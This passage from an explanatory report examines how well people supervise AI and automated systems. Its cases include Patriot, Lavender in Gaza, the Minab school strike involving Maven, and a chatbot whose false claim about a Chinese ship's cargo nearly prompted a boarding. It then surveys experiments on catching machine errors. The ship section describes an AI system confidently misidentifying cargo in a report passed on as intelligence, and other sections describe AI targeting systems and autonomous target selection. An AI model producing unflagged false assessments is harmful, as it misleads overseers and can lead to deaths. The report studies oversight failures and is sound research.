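Some mistakes soldiers have made closely resemble the ones people fear from a drone's vision software. In 2010, a US sniper killed a farmer he had seen climbing out of a ditch with something in his hand that looked like a weapon. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw figures moving on a nearby ridge, one with what looked like a weapon on their back. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the soldiers killed one and wounded four.

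More time does not always help people correct a misidentification. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. The crew believed the people inside were fighters on their way to attack a US team, although the vehicles changed direction several times and ended up 12 kilometres from it. Analysts watching the same video reported children but had no direct link to the troops on the ground. The drone crew gave those troops a more threatening description that left out the children. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots overrode the mistake and stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes of the kind Afghan women wear, but this was too late for many of the victims.

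In Kabul on 29 August 2021, US forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the suspicious containers in his car held water. The drone strike killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss in real time.

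In the Uruzgan, *Vincennes* and F/A-18 incidents, someone on the same side already had the right answer or suspected it: the analysts who saw children, the officer who suggested a commercial flight, and the crew of the early warning aircraft. The information either did not reach the decision-maker or did not persuade them. Adding another observer in such cases would achieve little unless the observer could speak directly to the decision-maker or stop the attack.

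A second opinion can also be wrong. Near Basra in 2003, two US pilots saw orange on some vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel marking them as friendly. They asked their controller, who wrongly told them no friendly forces were near. The pilots concluded the orange objects were rockets and attacked the vehicles, which were part of a British convoy, killing one soldier.

These cases show that human judgement is not an error-free standard for software to meet, but they don't provide an error rate. "About half" is a share of the casualties, not of the decisions, so troops could have misidentified one person in 20 or one in 20,000. The figure therefore can't be compared with Patriot's 18%.

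CNA concludes from the same operations that forces should leave fewer judgements to the last moment. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan planned more thoroughly, including by studying normal civilian life in an area before an operation. They harmed fewer civilians over time, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. Several policies changed at once, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

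### Drones that lose their radio link

Small attack drones in Ukraine often lose contact with their pilots shortly before impact, because of jamming or because they drop behind hills or buildings. Terminal guidance is one remedy. The pilot marks a target on the video while the link works, and software then tracks the object and steers the drone into it.

The pilot supervises the drone until the link fails. After that, the human is neither in the loop nor on it, because no signal to stop can reach the drone. A pilot who has marked a farmer by mistake cannot correct the error, and one who has marked a real target cannot call off the attack if a child runs up to it. The software can also lose the marked object and follow a similar one nearby. If the link fails a few seconds before impact, the pilot's earlier judgement probably still holds, but over several minutes the scene can change completely.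 Some drones avoid this gap by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and lets the pilot watch and steer until impact.

A drone that chooses its own target relies much more on its software. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency was describing an enemy's weapon, and its report contains little evidence of how well the selection works. If such a drone is out of contact, people can supervise it only by deciding where and when to launch it and what it may attack. Nobody sees the particular person or vehicle before the drone strikes, so human supervision catches none of its recognition errors.

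The F/A-18 may have been an early victim of a similar gap. In Hawley's account, a person's order led to the launch, and the interceptor's seeker found the aircraft after that. The crew could still have aborted the missile in flight, which the pilot of a jammed drone cannot do.

CNA argues that human control should cover the whole targeting process, not just the final decision to fire, and suggests first using autonomous weapons where civilians are rare or easy to distinguish. If a drone has no link to an operator, people can control it only through decisions made before launch. An army can forbid launching such drones near villages, for example, but no operator can intervene if one mistakes a farmer for a target.

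### The corrections that nobody reports

An inquiry into a single attack can establish what a system displayed, what else the crew could have known and how much time they had. It can also show that a particular safeguard can fail, but not how often it works.

Suppose that Patriot had labelled 100 friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003 and crews had stopped 98 of the launches, a catch rate of 98%. If the system had made only two such errors and crews had caught neither, the catch rate would have been zero, but there would still have been two shootdowns and two sets of inquiries. Hawley mentions reports of close calls during the 1991 war, but these are anecdotal, so no one can calculate a rate from them.

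Successful corrections seldom appear in the records because they usually leave nothing to investigate. A crew that holds fire may never learn whether the aircraft was friendly, and the pilot may never learn of the danger. On 8 June 1988, a US warship repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing in Dubai. The airliner turned as instructed and nearly collided with another. Investigators knew about this case because Dubai's air traffic controllers had formally protested. The Flight 655 investigators also counted 150 radio challenges by US ships in the Gulf over the previous month, only two of them to commercial aircraft. This count gives some idea of how much routine identification work preceded the disaster, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the crews made and corrected.

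Some failures also go unrecorded, because a misidentified civilian can remain in the records as a dead combatant if nobody establishes who the victims were. In Kunar, the local police told the soldiers about the girls within an hour, but in Kabul the US military defended its strike for more than two weeks before admitting the mistake. Incident reports therefore omit an unknown number of errors, both caught and missed, and the true catch rate could be higher or lower than they suggest.

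First accounts can also repeat the mistake that caused the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first announced that Flight 655 had been diving and was outside its air corridor. The investigation found that it had been climbing and was inside the corridor. The Navy could correct the crew's account largely because Aegis had recorded the data. If armed forces kept similar recordings of alarms after which crews held fire, and later established what had triggered them, they could start to measure how often supervisors catch a system's errors.

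## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Patriot crews judged one radar track at a time, often within a minute. In Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026, software helped armed forces work through long lists of people and buildings, many of which they had time to check. It is hard to establish how well anyone checked them, because most of the evidence comes from journalists and unnamed officers, and the Israeli and US militaries have disclosed much less about these decisions than investigators disclosed about the Patriot shootdowns.

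### Lavender

The Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets, according to +972's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

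By the officers' account, Lavender learned from data on known militants and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Commanders set the score at which someone became a potential target. Staff checked several hundred results by hand and found about 90% correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists, without requiring them to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

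At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. If a tenth of the labels on the whole list were wrong, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Ten minutes per name would have taken about 6,200 hours. Fifty officers could have done that in under two weeks, which is a lot of work in wartime but feasible for a large army.

Checking a target's sex can catch some errors. The officers believed that the military wings had no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake, and the check would almost never remove a real militant. Like a line of code that flags loan applicants under eighteen, the check is quick and reliable but finds only one kind of obvious error. Most of the mistakes that the officers described to +972 were of other kinds. Lavender marked police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's,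 people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

The phone case is an input error because the system applied correct data about the previous owner to the new one. An officer would have needed independent information about who was now carrying the phone to catch it. Twenty seconds is longer than most deadlines in the time pressure experiments, but the participants had the relevant evidence in front of them.

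Orders or workload may explain the officers' short reviews better than automation bias does, although their account is often cited as an example of it. If the account is accurate, the army knew roughly how often the system was wrong and told its officers to adopt the lists anyway, so an officer may comply without trusting the software. Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments were also warier of a targeting system than of human analysts.

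The Israeli military rejected much of this account. In a statement the Guardian published, it denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a directive can require an independent examination that busy officers reduce to 20 seconds. But the statement gives no review times, and the officers' figures describe their own work in one period of the war.

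Lauren Kahn, who ran the aircraft experiments with Horowitz, and her co-authors have used later reporting to question the 20-second claim. They point instead to the thresholds commanders set. This affects where a remedy should go, because a careful reviewer can do little about a threshold that lets through too many wrong names.

Suppose a strict cut-off would have marked 10,000 people, 2% of them wrongly (both figures are invented), while a looser one marked 37,000, 10% of them wrongly. The strict list contains 200 mistakes and the loose one 3,700, so reviewers would have to catch about 95% of the loose list's errors to reduce them to 200. The loose list also contains more than three times as many real militants, which is presumably why a commander would choose it.

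Commanders also set limits on how many bystanders a strike could kill. According to +972, the army at one stage accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant that Lavender marked. A supervisor who caught every error would have removed 3,700 names from the list, but that would not have protected the families and neighbours of the people Lavender had classified correctly.

### How the Minab school became a target

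On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175. The Decoder gave an estimate of 120, which covers only children.

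News reports from March to July describe the following sequence:

1. The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall between them appeared some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that Air Force Times describes. By 2026 the school had been open for several years.
2. In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged it. The military's systems did not share information properly, and the people who needed the analyst's note never saw it, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.
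3. Officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026).
4. The Pentagon's software for developing targets displayed repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored these for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
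5. US forces fired a Tomahawk cruise missile at the school during their attack on the base next door.

Some of this is well established from public evidence. Satellite images show the wall, and the school had a website and posted on social media. Just Security notes that video shows a Tomahawk striking the neighbouring base that day, that missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and that no country in the war other than the United States is known to have the weapon.

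The account of the steps inside the US military relies on unnamed officials. They agree that the data was outdated, and several news organisations reported this separately, but some of the officials may have spoken to more than one organisation. The claim that warnings were ignored has weaker support because it comes from three sources who spoke to one broadcaster.

### The unpublished inquiry

President Trump had suggested that Iran might be to blame. Within two weeks, a preliminary US inquiry found that Iran was not to blame, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times, and the military then opened a formal investigation. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, yet the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

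A general from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. Central Command then held on to it. An official told CNN that the investigators needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

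Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to expect publication after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds that the report had been nearly finished for months.

Separately, The Straits Times (2026) reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran. Criminal responsibility depends on more than whether someone could have caught the error. A full account of the strike would have to identify who reviewed the target, who had the authority to remove it, and what was on the reviewers' screens.

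### What Maven had to do with it

US officials told the Arms Control Association and others that the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. According to The Decoder, a version of Anthropic's language model Claude was embedded in Maven, and the combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports do not show that Maven selected the school. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had.

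Unnamed officials have mostly played down the role of AI. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and Just Security reports that officials thought an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have introduced the error. These officials may have reasons to protect a programme the Pentagon is expanding, but their account fits the other evidence that the wrong entry was years old and that people had created and kept it.

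Even so, Maven may have made the error more dangerous. Semafor notes that automation increases the number of strikes a military can carry out, so a small share of errors can kill many people. If the school was the only wrong entry among 1,000 targets, which nobody outside the military can confirm, the list was 99.9% correct and the error still killed more than 100 children. A staff that could prepare only 50 targets a day might have made the same mistake, but it would have had to choose which 50 to strike first and might not have included a side building at a naval base.

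### What a reviewer could have known

The fault officials describe is an input error, like the mistyped age. A building beside a naval base looks like a plausible part of the base, so the error resembles the 39-year-old entered as 29 more than the nine-year-old. A reviewer scanning the list for odd entries would have had no reason to stop at the building.

Comparing the coordinates with the Defense Intelligence Agency's record would not have helped either, because officers had derived the coordinates from that record. Equifax's staff had the same problem when they sent a disputed debt back to the lender that had reported it. Several reviewers can approve a target in this way without any of them consulting a second source.

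Second sources existed, including satellite images that showed separate entrances and a play area (The Washington Post, 2026). Anyone searching for the school by name could have found its website, but a reviewer who thought the building was military would have had to search by location. The 2019 note was the best source because a trained analyst had already done the analysis, but it was not where the reviewers could see it. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of availability. With the images, the failure may have been one of noticing or interpretation, but without the official report there is no way to tell whether any reviewer looked at a recent image.

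Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 25 analysts one 40-hour week, which supports the view that more checking was feasible. The building was a fixed target and had been a school for years, so analysts could have established its status long before the war. The pace of strikes on the first day is therefore weak evidence of how much time was available to check it. Planners may still have been short of time if commanders gave them the list late, or if the same analysts had to look for mobile missile launchers.

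If CNN's sources are right, the software flagged the problem and people dismissed the warning, so this was not an omission error. In that case, they trusted an old classification too much and a correct warning about it too little, which more scepticism about software in general would not have fixed.

Staff could easily get used to dismissing such warnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that the system flags 400 of 1,000 targets because their records are old, and that four of the 400 are really wrong. A planner who skips every warning will be right 99% of the time, and will not find out about the four errors until after the strike. If each check takes two hours, staff will need 200 hours to find each error. That would be a poor use of a loan officer's time, but it is little time to spend when a target might be a school.

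The commander could also have left the flagged targets out of the first wave until someone had rechecked them. Waiting would have had a military disadvantage, since an enemy already under attack can move people and equipment out of the remaining sites. That might be a strong objection for a missile battery, but it is weaker for an outlying building that nobody had looked at for years.

### Changes since the strike

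The US military has modified its AI targeting since Minab, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report. The main change, as summarised in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), is that Palantir upgraded its Maven system to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

Whether that change would have saved the school depends on which sources the software checks. Rechecking the same outdated record would produce the same result, but finding a note like the analyst's, or comparing an old image with a new one, could expose the kind of error that reviewers apparently missed. Having software do the first check also helps if the problem was that busy people skipped it. However, supervisors who know the software has already checked its sources may be less inclined to do so themselves.

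No public information shows whether officials can still dismiss a warning for the sake of speed. In January, before the war, Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, according to CNN. A requirement to verify old records can seem like such a barrier, and its value may become clear only when a record turns out to be wrong.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

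An analyst at a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

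Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

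This was probably closer to a recognition error than to an input error, because the chatbot seems to have misinterpreted its material, though some of that material may also have been wrong. Either way, the officials could compare the conclusion with the underlying intelligence, which the Minab reviewers may have lacked or not used.

Nobody has explained publicly why officials checked the evidence. They may have doubted the claim, or they may routinely recheck evidence before a risky operation. The stakes could have helped, since boarding a Chinese ship could have led to a conflict between two nuclear powers. The boarding was a single, unusual act that officials could give their full attention, while the school was one of about 1,000 targets that day. The decision about the ship also had a safe default, since nothing would happen to the crew unless someone ordered the boarding to go ahead.

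Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That reasonably describes the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer and passed it on, although it isn't known what checks the analyst made. It fits the other people in the chain less well, because they received a document in a familiar format and apparently did not know that a chatbot had produced its central claim. They trusted a colleague, much as the officer on the *Vincennes* did, rather than placing too much trust in the chatbot.

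Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. If the analyst had added a sentence to the report saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo, every later reader would have had a reason to check.

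The ship is a rare example of a caught error that became public, and only because people talked to reporters. The officials caught it late, after at least one analyst had missed it and forces had begun to move. According to Schuler's summary of CNN's reporting, US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. A false report that doesn't lead to a dramatic operation may never be rechecked and could stay in a database for years, like the old record of the school.

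## Experiments on helping people catch machine errors

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship went back to the evidence behind the report. Researchers have tried many ways to get people to check the evidence more often, mostly in medicine, office work and online puzzles rather than in lending or targeting. A remedy that raises both the catch rate and the false override rate may work no better than telling staff to be suspicious. Many of the experiments measured only one of these rates.

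### Judging the case first

A loan officer could write down their judgment of an application before seeing the score, and a drone operator could say what a man is carrying before the software labels him. Both would have to look at the evidence first, and would then have their own judgment to compare with the output.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports an experiment in which physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. Some saw an AI's advice along with the clinical information, some saw it only after making an initial diagnosis, and some got no advice. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice did best. They studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

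Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no such advantage in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. Those who consulted a chatbot from the start scored 85% on difficult cases and those who answered first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Without the chatbot, physicians scored 75%. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial did not measure how often physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot, and Everett and colleagues saw signs that this influenced the chatbot's analysis, which was meant to be independent. A chatbot influenced in this way is less likely to expose a physician's mistake.

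People can still abandon a correct judgement after committing to it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiography examinations, saw an AI's feedback and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong; among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Everyone answered before seeing the feedback, so these figures don't show how much worse people would have done had they seen it first.

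Confidence in a first answer can lead people to keep it when an AI disagrees, whether or not their answer is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI. For each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, the odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42%, after adjusting for whether the AI was right.

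Answering before seeing the machine's recommendation can work under a deadline, if people manage to answer in time. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made emergency decisions, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion, against a countdown. When a wrong recommendation appeared, 31 participants had already chosen the right answer, and 29 kept it. Another 27 had already chosen the wrong answer, and 26 kept their answer. Of the 12 who had not yet answered, half got it right. Most failures therefore came from people's own misjudgements, which no remedy for automation bias would have fixed. The 12 late answerers may have had harder cases or less skill, so their 50% is weak evidence that waiting for the recommendation hurt them.

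Answering first also helped under the softer deadline in the alien-medicine puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, but it took longer. A bank can usually spare the extra time, but a drone operator often can't. Hiding the labels until the operator has answered would also remove any help the labels give in noticing people the operator had missed.

*The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, notes that advice arriving after a diagnosis makes disagreements more obvious and can threaten senior experts, whose standing rests on their own judgement. A senior loan officer might feel similarly threatened and reject a score because it contradicts a decision already on file.

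### Delays and compulsory questions

Having people answer before they see the machine's output is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which keep people from accepting an output automatically. Others make people wait or answer a question. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these methods reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, mainly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reported that they also reduced reliance on correct advice. People therefore caught more errors partly because they overrode the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

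Later results are worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three such methods failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested questions on 214 people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group answered a question about what the AI had assumed, another answered one about what would happen if an important step failed, and a third answered both. None of the groups accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than people who just clicked "Proceed". The question about assumptions had the best raw results, but after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, it was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. This evidence gives a bank little reason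 to adopt it.

People who are made to wait before using AI do not necessarily spend the time thinking. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, asked 398 people to write an essay on the four-day week and then to judge, without help, eight AI-written passages, half of which were flawed. One group could not have the chatbot write text for them until they had set out a position and an argument for it. Another group was meant to wait just as long, whatever they had written. Of the 60 people in that second group whose wait ended, 16 still had an empty page.

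Both groups found and correctly diagnosed about 44% of the flaws, compared with 38% for people who had the full chatbot from the start, but the difference was not significant. The people who had to work for access spent almost five minutes longer on the essay and then almost five minutes less on the passages, so the early effort may have saved time later without helping them catch more errors. Nobody was overriding a live recommendation, so this is an indirect test.

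Starting a task without AI is riskier when time is short. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to reach a decision from a set of documents and justify it in an essay. People who began without the chatbot wrote better essays when they had 30 minutes, but those who had it from the start did better when they had only 10. The essay scores don't measure how many AI errors people caught, but a manager who makes rushed staff work alone first could well get worse decisions.

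The effect of a delay depends on whether it comes before accepting the machine's label or before overriding it. The experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* showed that people correct fewer wrong labels when a correction takes extra work. A bank that requires a written justification for every override but only a click for every acceptance therefore discourages corrections. Delaying each acceptance by ten seconds would add about 28 hours over 10,000 applications. If a drone operator must approve each strike (in the loop), the same delay could let a real target escape. If the operator only supervises and can intervene (on the loop), the delay would help only if the weapon also waited.

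### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are meant to let supervisors check a machine's reasoning, but they can also make a wrong result more convincing. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate.

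The difficulty of checking may explain much of the disagreement between experiments. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem unaided. By that standard, "applicant under 18" is an excellent explanation because the officer can check it against a passport in seconds. A drone operator can check "combatant, because of the shape of the object" only by looking at the same blurred video again. Neither explanation has been tested in an experiment, but the contrast follows directly from the finding.

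Some experiments that seem to support explanations did not measure how often people caught the machine's errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasons made people less likely to reject correct suggestions about tutoring, while highlighting parts of the text made no clear difference. A lower false override rate is useful, but the rate would also fall if people simply agreed with everything. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations of fairness on 48 people making parole decisions. They agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the explanations and 57% with them, not a significant change. Because that measure combines right and wrong recommendations, even a large change would not have shown whether people caught more errors.

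Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) describes an online experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton. A simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants recognise the bias, but their decisions were no better on average. To decide better, they also had to know how far to correct the advice. A wrong birth date is easier to correct, because the document that exposes the error also shows the right date.

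A confidence score takes less effort to read. If the software labels a man a combatant with 55% confidence, the operator knows to look again. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that confidence levels, written explanations and questions posed by the AI reduced reliance on wrong outputs the most, while visual explanations did less. This is encouraging for displays that must be read quickly, but it doesn't show that they would help under a deadline. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, showing more of the system's reasoning did not reduce the effect of a short time limit.

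A confidence score is useful only if it drops when the system is wrong. It probably won't drop for a mistyped age, since a scoring model treats a 39-year-old entered as 29 exactly like a real 29-year-old. The Minab error was similar, because the old record looked like any other. Low confidence is more likely for a recognition error, but software trained on few images of farmland may misidentify a rake with high confidence. The high score would then discourage the operator from checking a case that needed review.

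### Training and planted errors

Training is attractive for drone crews because it takes no time when a case arrives. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias, and recommends showing operators cases that the system got wrong. But people who have watched a system fail may distrust it even where it is reliable. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), 234 participants practised finding an AI's weaknesses. Afterwards they relied on it less, but not more appropriately. This suggests that a course made up of failures mostly makes people more willing to override the system.

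Teaching people the task itself may help more. The West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* were better than the public at recognising aircraft and followed wrong advice less often, though they had not been randomly assigned to training. A drone crew could similarly practise telling rakes from rifles in poor video, with some clips labelled correctly and others incorrectly.

Feedback on past decisions is another form of training. In the experiment Walter describes, it improved participants' decisions and their ability to recognise bias. Feedback made predictions worse in Green and Chen's loan experiment, but a default is partly bad luck, so it is weak evidence that approving the loan was a mistake. Telling an officer that they missed a wrong birth year is clearer feedback. Walter recommends feedback only in stable settings, where the system, the task and the person stay the same.

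Most supervisors rarely get to learn from machine errors, because the errors are rare and the missed ones stay hidden. Airports deal with a similar problem by showing baggage screeners fake threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how software inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards whether they found it. Screeners therefore see threats more often, get regular feedback, and leave a record of how many they catch.

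Planting threats probably also raises false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people searched for targets that were present in either half of the images or only about 2%. When targets were rare, people found fewer of them but also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they had a higher threshold for reporting a target. They also looked at fewer objects in each image, so they missed some targets because they searched less thoroughly. Planting threats should lower the threshold and make searches more thorough. The extra false alarms are acceptable when the target is a bomb.

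Planting errors might not help a bank. Suppose that 1% of loan decisions are wrong, and the bank plants enough errors to bring the rate that officers see to 10%. Suppose also that the earlier officer, who has only the application form, adopts the threshold that is best for a 10% error rate when missed errors and false overrides are equally bad. The officer would catch about 67% of errors but wrongly override about 1.6% of correct decisions. Over 10,000 real decisions, the officer would fix 67 errors and create 159. With the threshold suited to the true error rate, the officer would fix 31 and create 11. Planted errors help such an officer only if they also lead the officer to search more carefully, or if a missed error is much worse than a false override.

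*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes drills that secretly insert mistakes into an AI's output and record whether users reject them. It does not test how well the drills work. A bank can plant the mistake in the file of an invented applicant. A false "combatant" label on a real person in a live video feed could get that person killed if the drill went wrong, so a targeting unit would have to confine drills to simulators or recorded footage, where the crew would know that no one's life was at stake.

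### Holding people responsible

Rahwan expected people who bear the consequences of mistakes to make fewer of them. In the closest recent test, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with money at stake asked for AI advice much less often and were more willing to withhold an answer, which for a drone operator would mean holding fire. The stakes increased the share of correct answers when people had the advice but made no meaningful difference when they didn't, which suggests that the money made people more careful about the AI rather than generally better at the task. Having AI advice still made them less willing to say "I don't know", by about as much as it did without money at stake.

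A bonus for correct answers is a weaker incentive than the threat of a court martial. Stressing people's responsibility had no clear effect in the small study by Kupfer and colleagues. Higher stakes can make people look harder, but they don't supply missing evidence, such as a passport that isn't in the file.

Incentives can also discourage people from checking or overriding a system. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it was right. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used income data to send debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, many employees passed the notices on without proper review, partly because managers set volume targets. Reviewing a random sample of both acceptances and overrides would be fairer to the officer, but this is an inference from those failures and has not been tested.

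### Sending fewer cases to a person

All of these remedies require people to attend to every case, though the machine gets most cases right. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades and the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure how many errors participants caught, and few studies have tested selective review directly, so the case for it rests mostly on the fact that checking fewer cases leaves more time for each.

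A system that sends only low-confidence cases to a person will miss the mistyped age, just as the bank does by reviewing only middling scores. The EDPS suggests also looking for contradictions, such as a welfare application whose declared income conflicts with the records. A lender can do this by having software read the date of birth from an identity document, compare it with the typed one, and send mismatches to an officer before anyone refuses the loan.

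Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applications contain a wrong birth date and that the software misreads 1% of the documents. It would flag nearly all of the 100 errors and about 99 correct applications. Checking the flagged applications at two minutes each would take the officer less than seven hours, compared with 333 hours for checking every file. About half of the warnings would be correct, which would give the officer good reason to keep taking them seriously. The check also works as well in a busy month as in a quiet one, as long as no flagged application is refused before the officer has checked it.

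These figures are invented. If the software also filled in the form from the same scan, a misreading would appear in both places and the check would miss it. The check also covers only facts that appear on a document. How reliably busy officers resolve such mismatches is untested, though the child welfare workers in Allegheny County, who could look up the true records, show that staff can correct wrong inputs in real cases.

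A targeting cell, the group that prepares and reviews targets, could require a second source that does not draw on the same database as the first. Maven's new recheck of the underlying intelligence meets that requirement only if it uses evidence from a different origin. Suppose records are wrong for 10 of 1,000 nominated sites, and recent images expose eight of those errors, leaving two. If the second source is instead another report copied from the same record, all ten errors remain, even though every file lists two sources.

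The rule would also block valid strikes. If no second source arrived in time for 15% of the 990 valid targets, the force would delay or lose about 149 of them to prevent eight wrongful attacks. That is worthwhile if a wrongful attack is more than about 19 times as bad as a lost target. Staff can reduce these delays and losses for fixed sites by checking the sites long before a war. If a drone happens to film a man, a second source may never arrive, and the rule then protects him only if the weapon cannot fire without one.

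The second source needs a reviewer who hasn't seen the first source's answer. The EDPS distinguishes between a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision and two reviewers who work separately without seeing each other's answers. Skitka's pairs, who shared one aid, caught no more errors than people working alone. Giving one analyst the new image without the database's label would avoid having both analysts rely on the same aid, but whether this would expose more misidentified sites is untested.

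## What the law asks of the human supervisor

Most laws require only that someone can step in, and few require a second source or a separate reviewer. The rules for credit are more detailed than those for weapons, though some of the most specific ones do not apply yet.

### When a credit score is the decision

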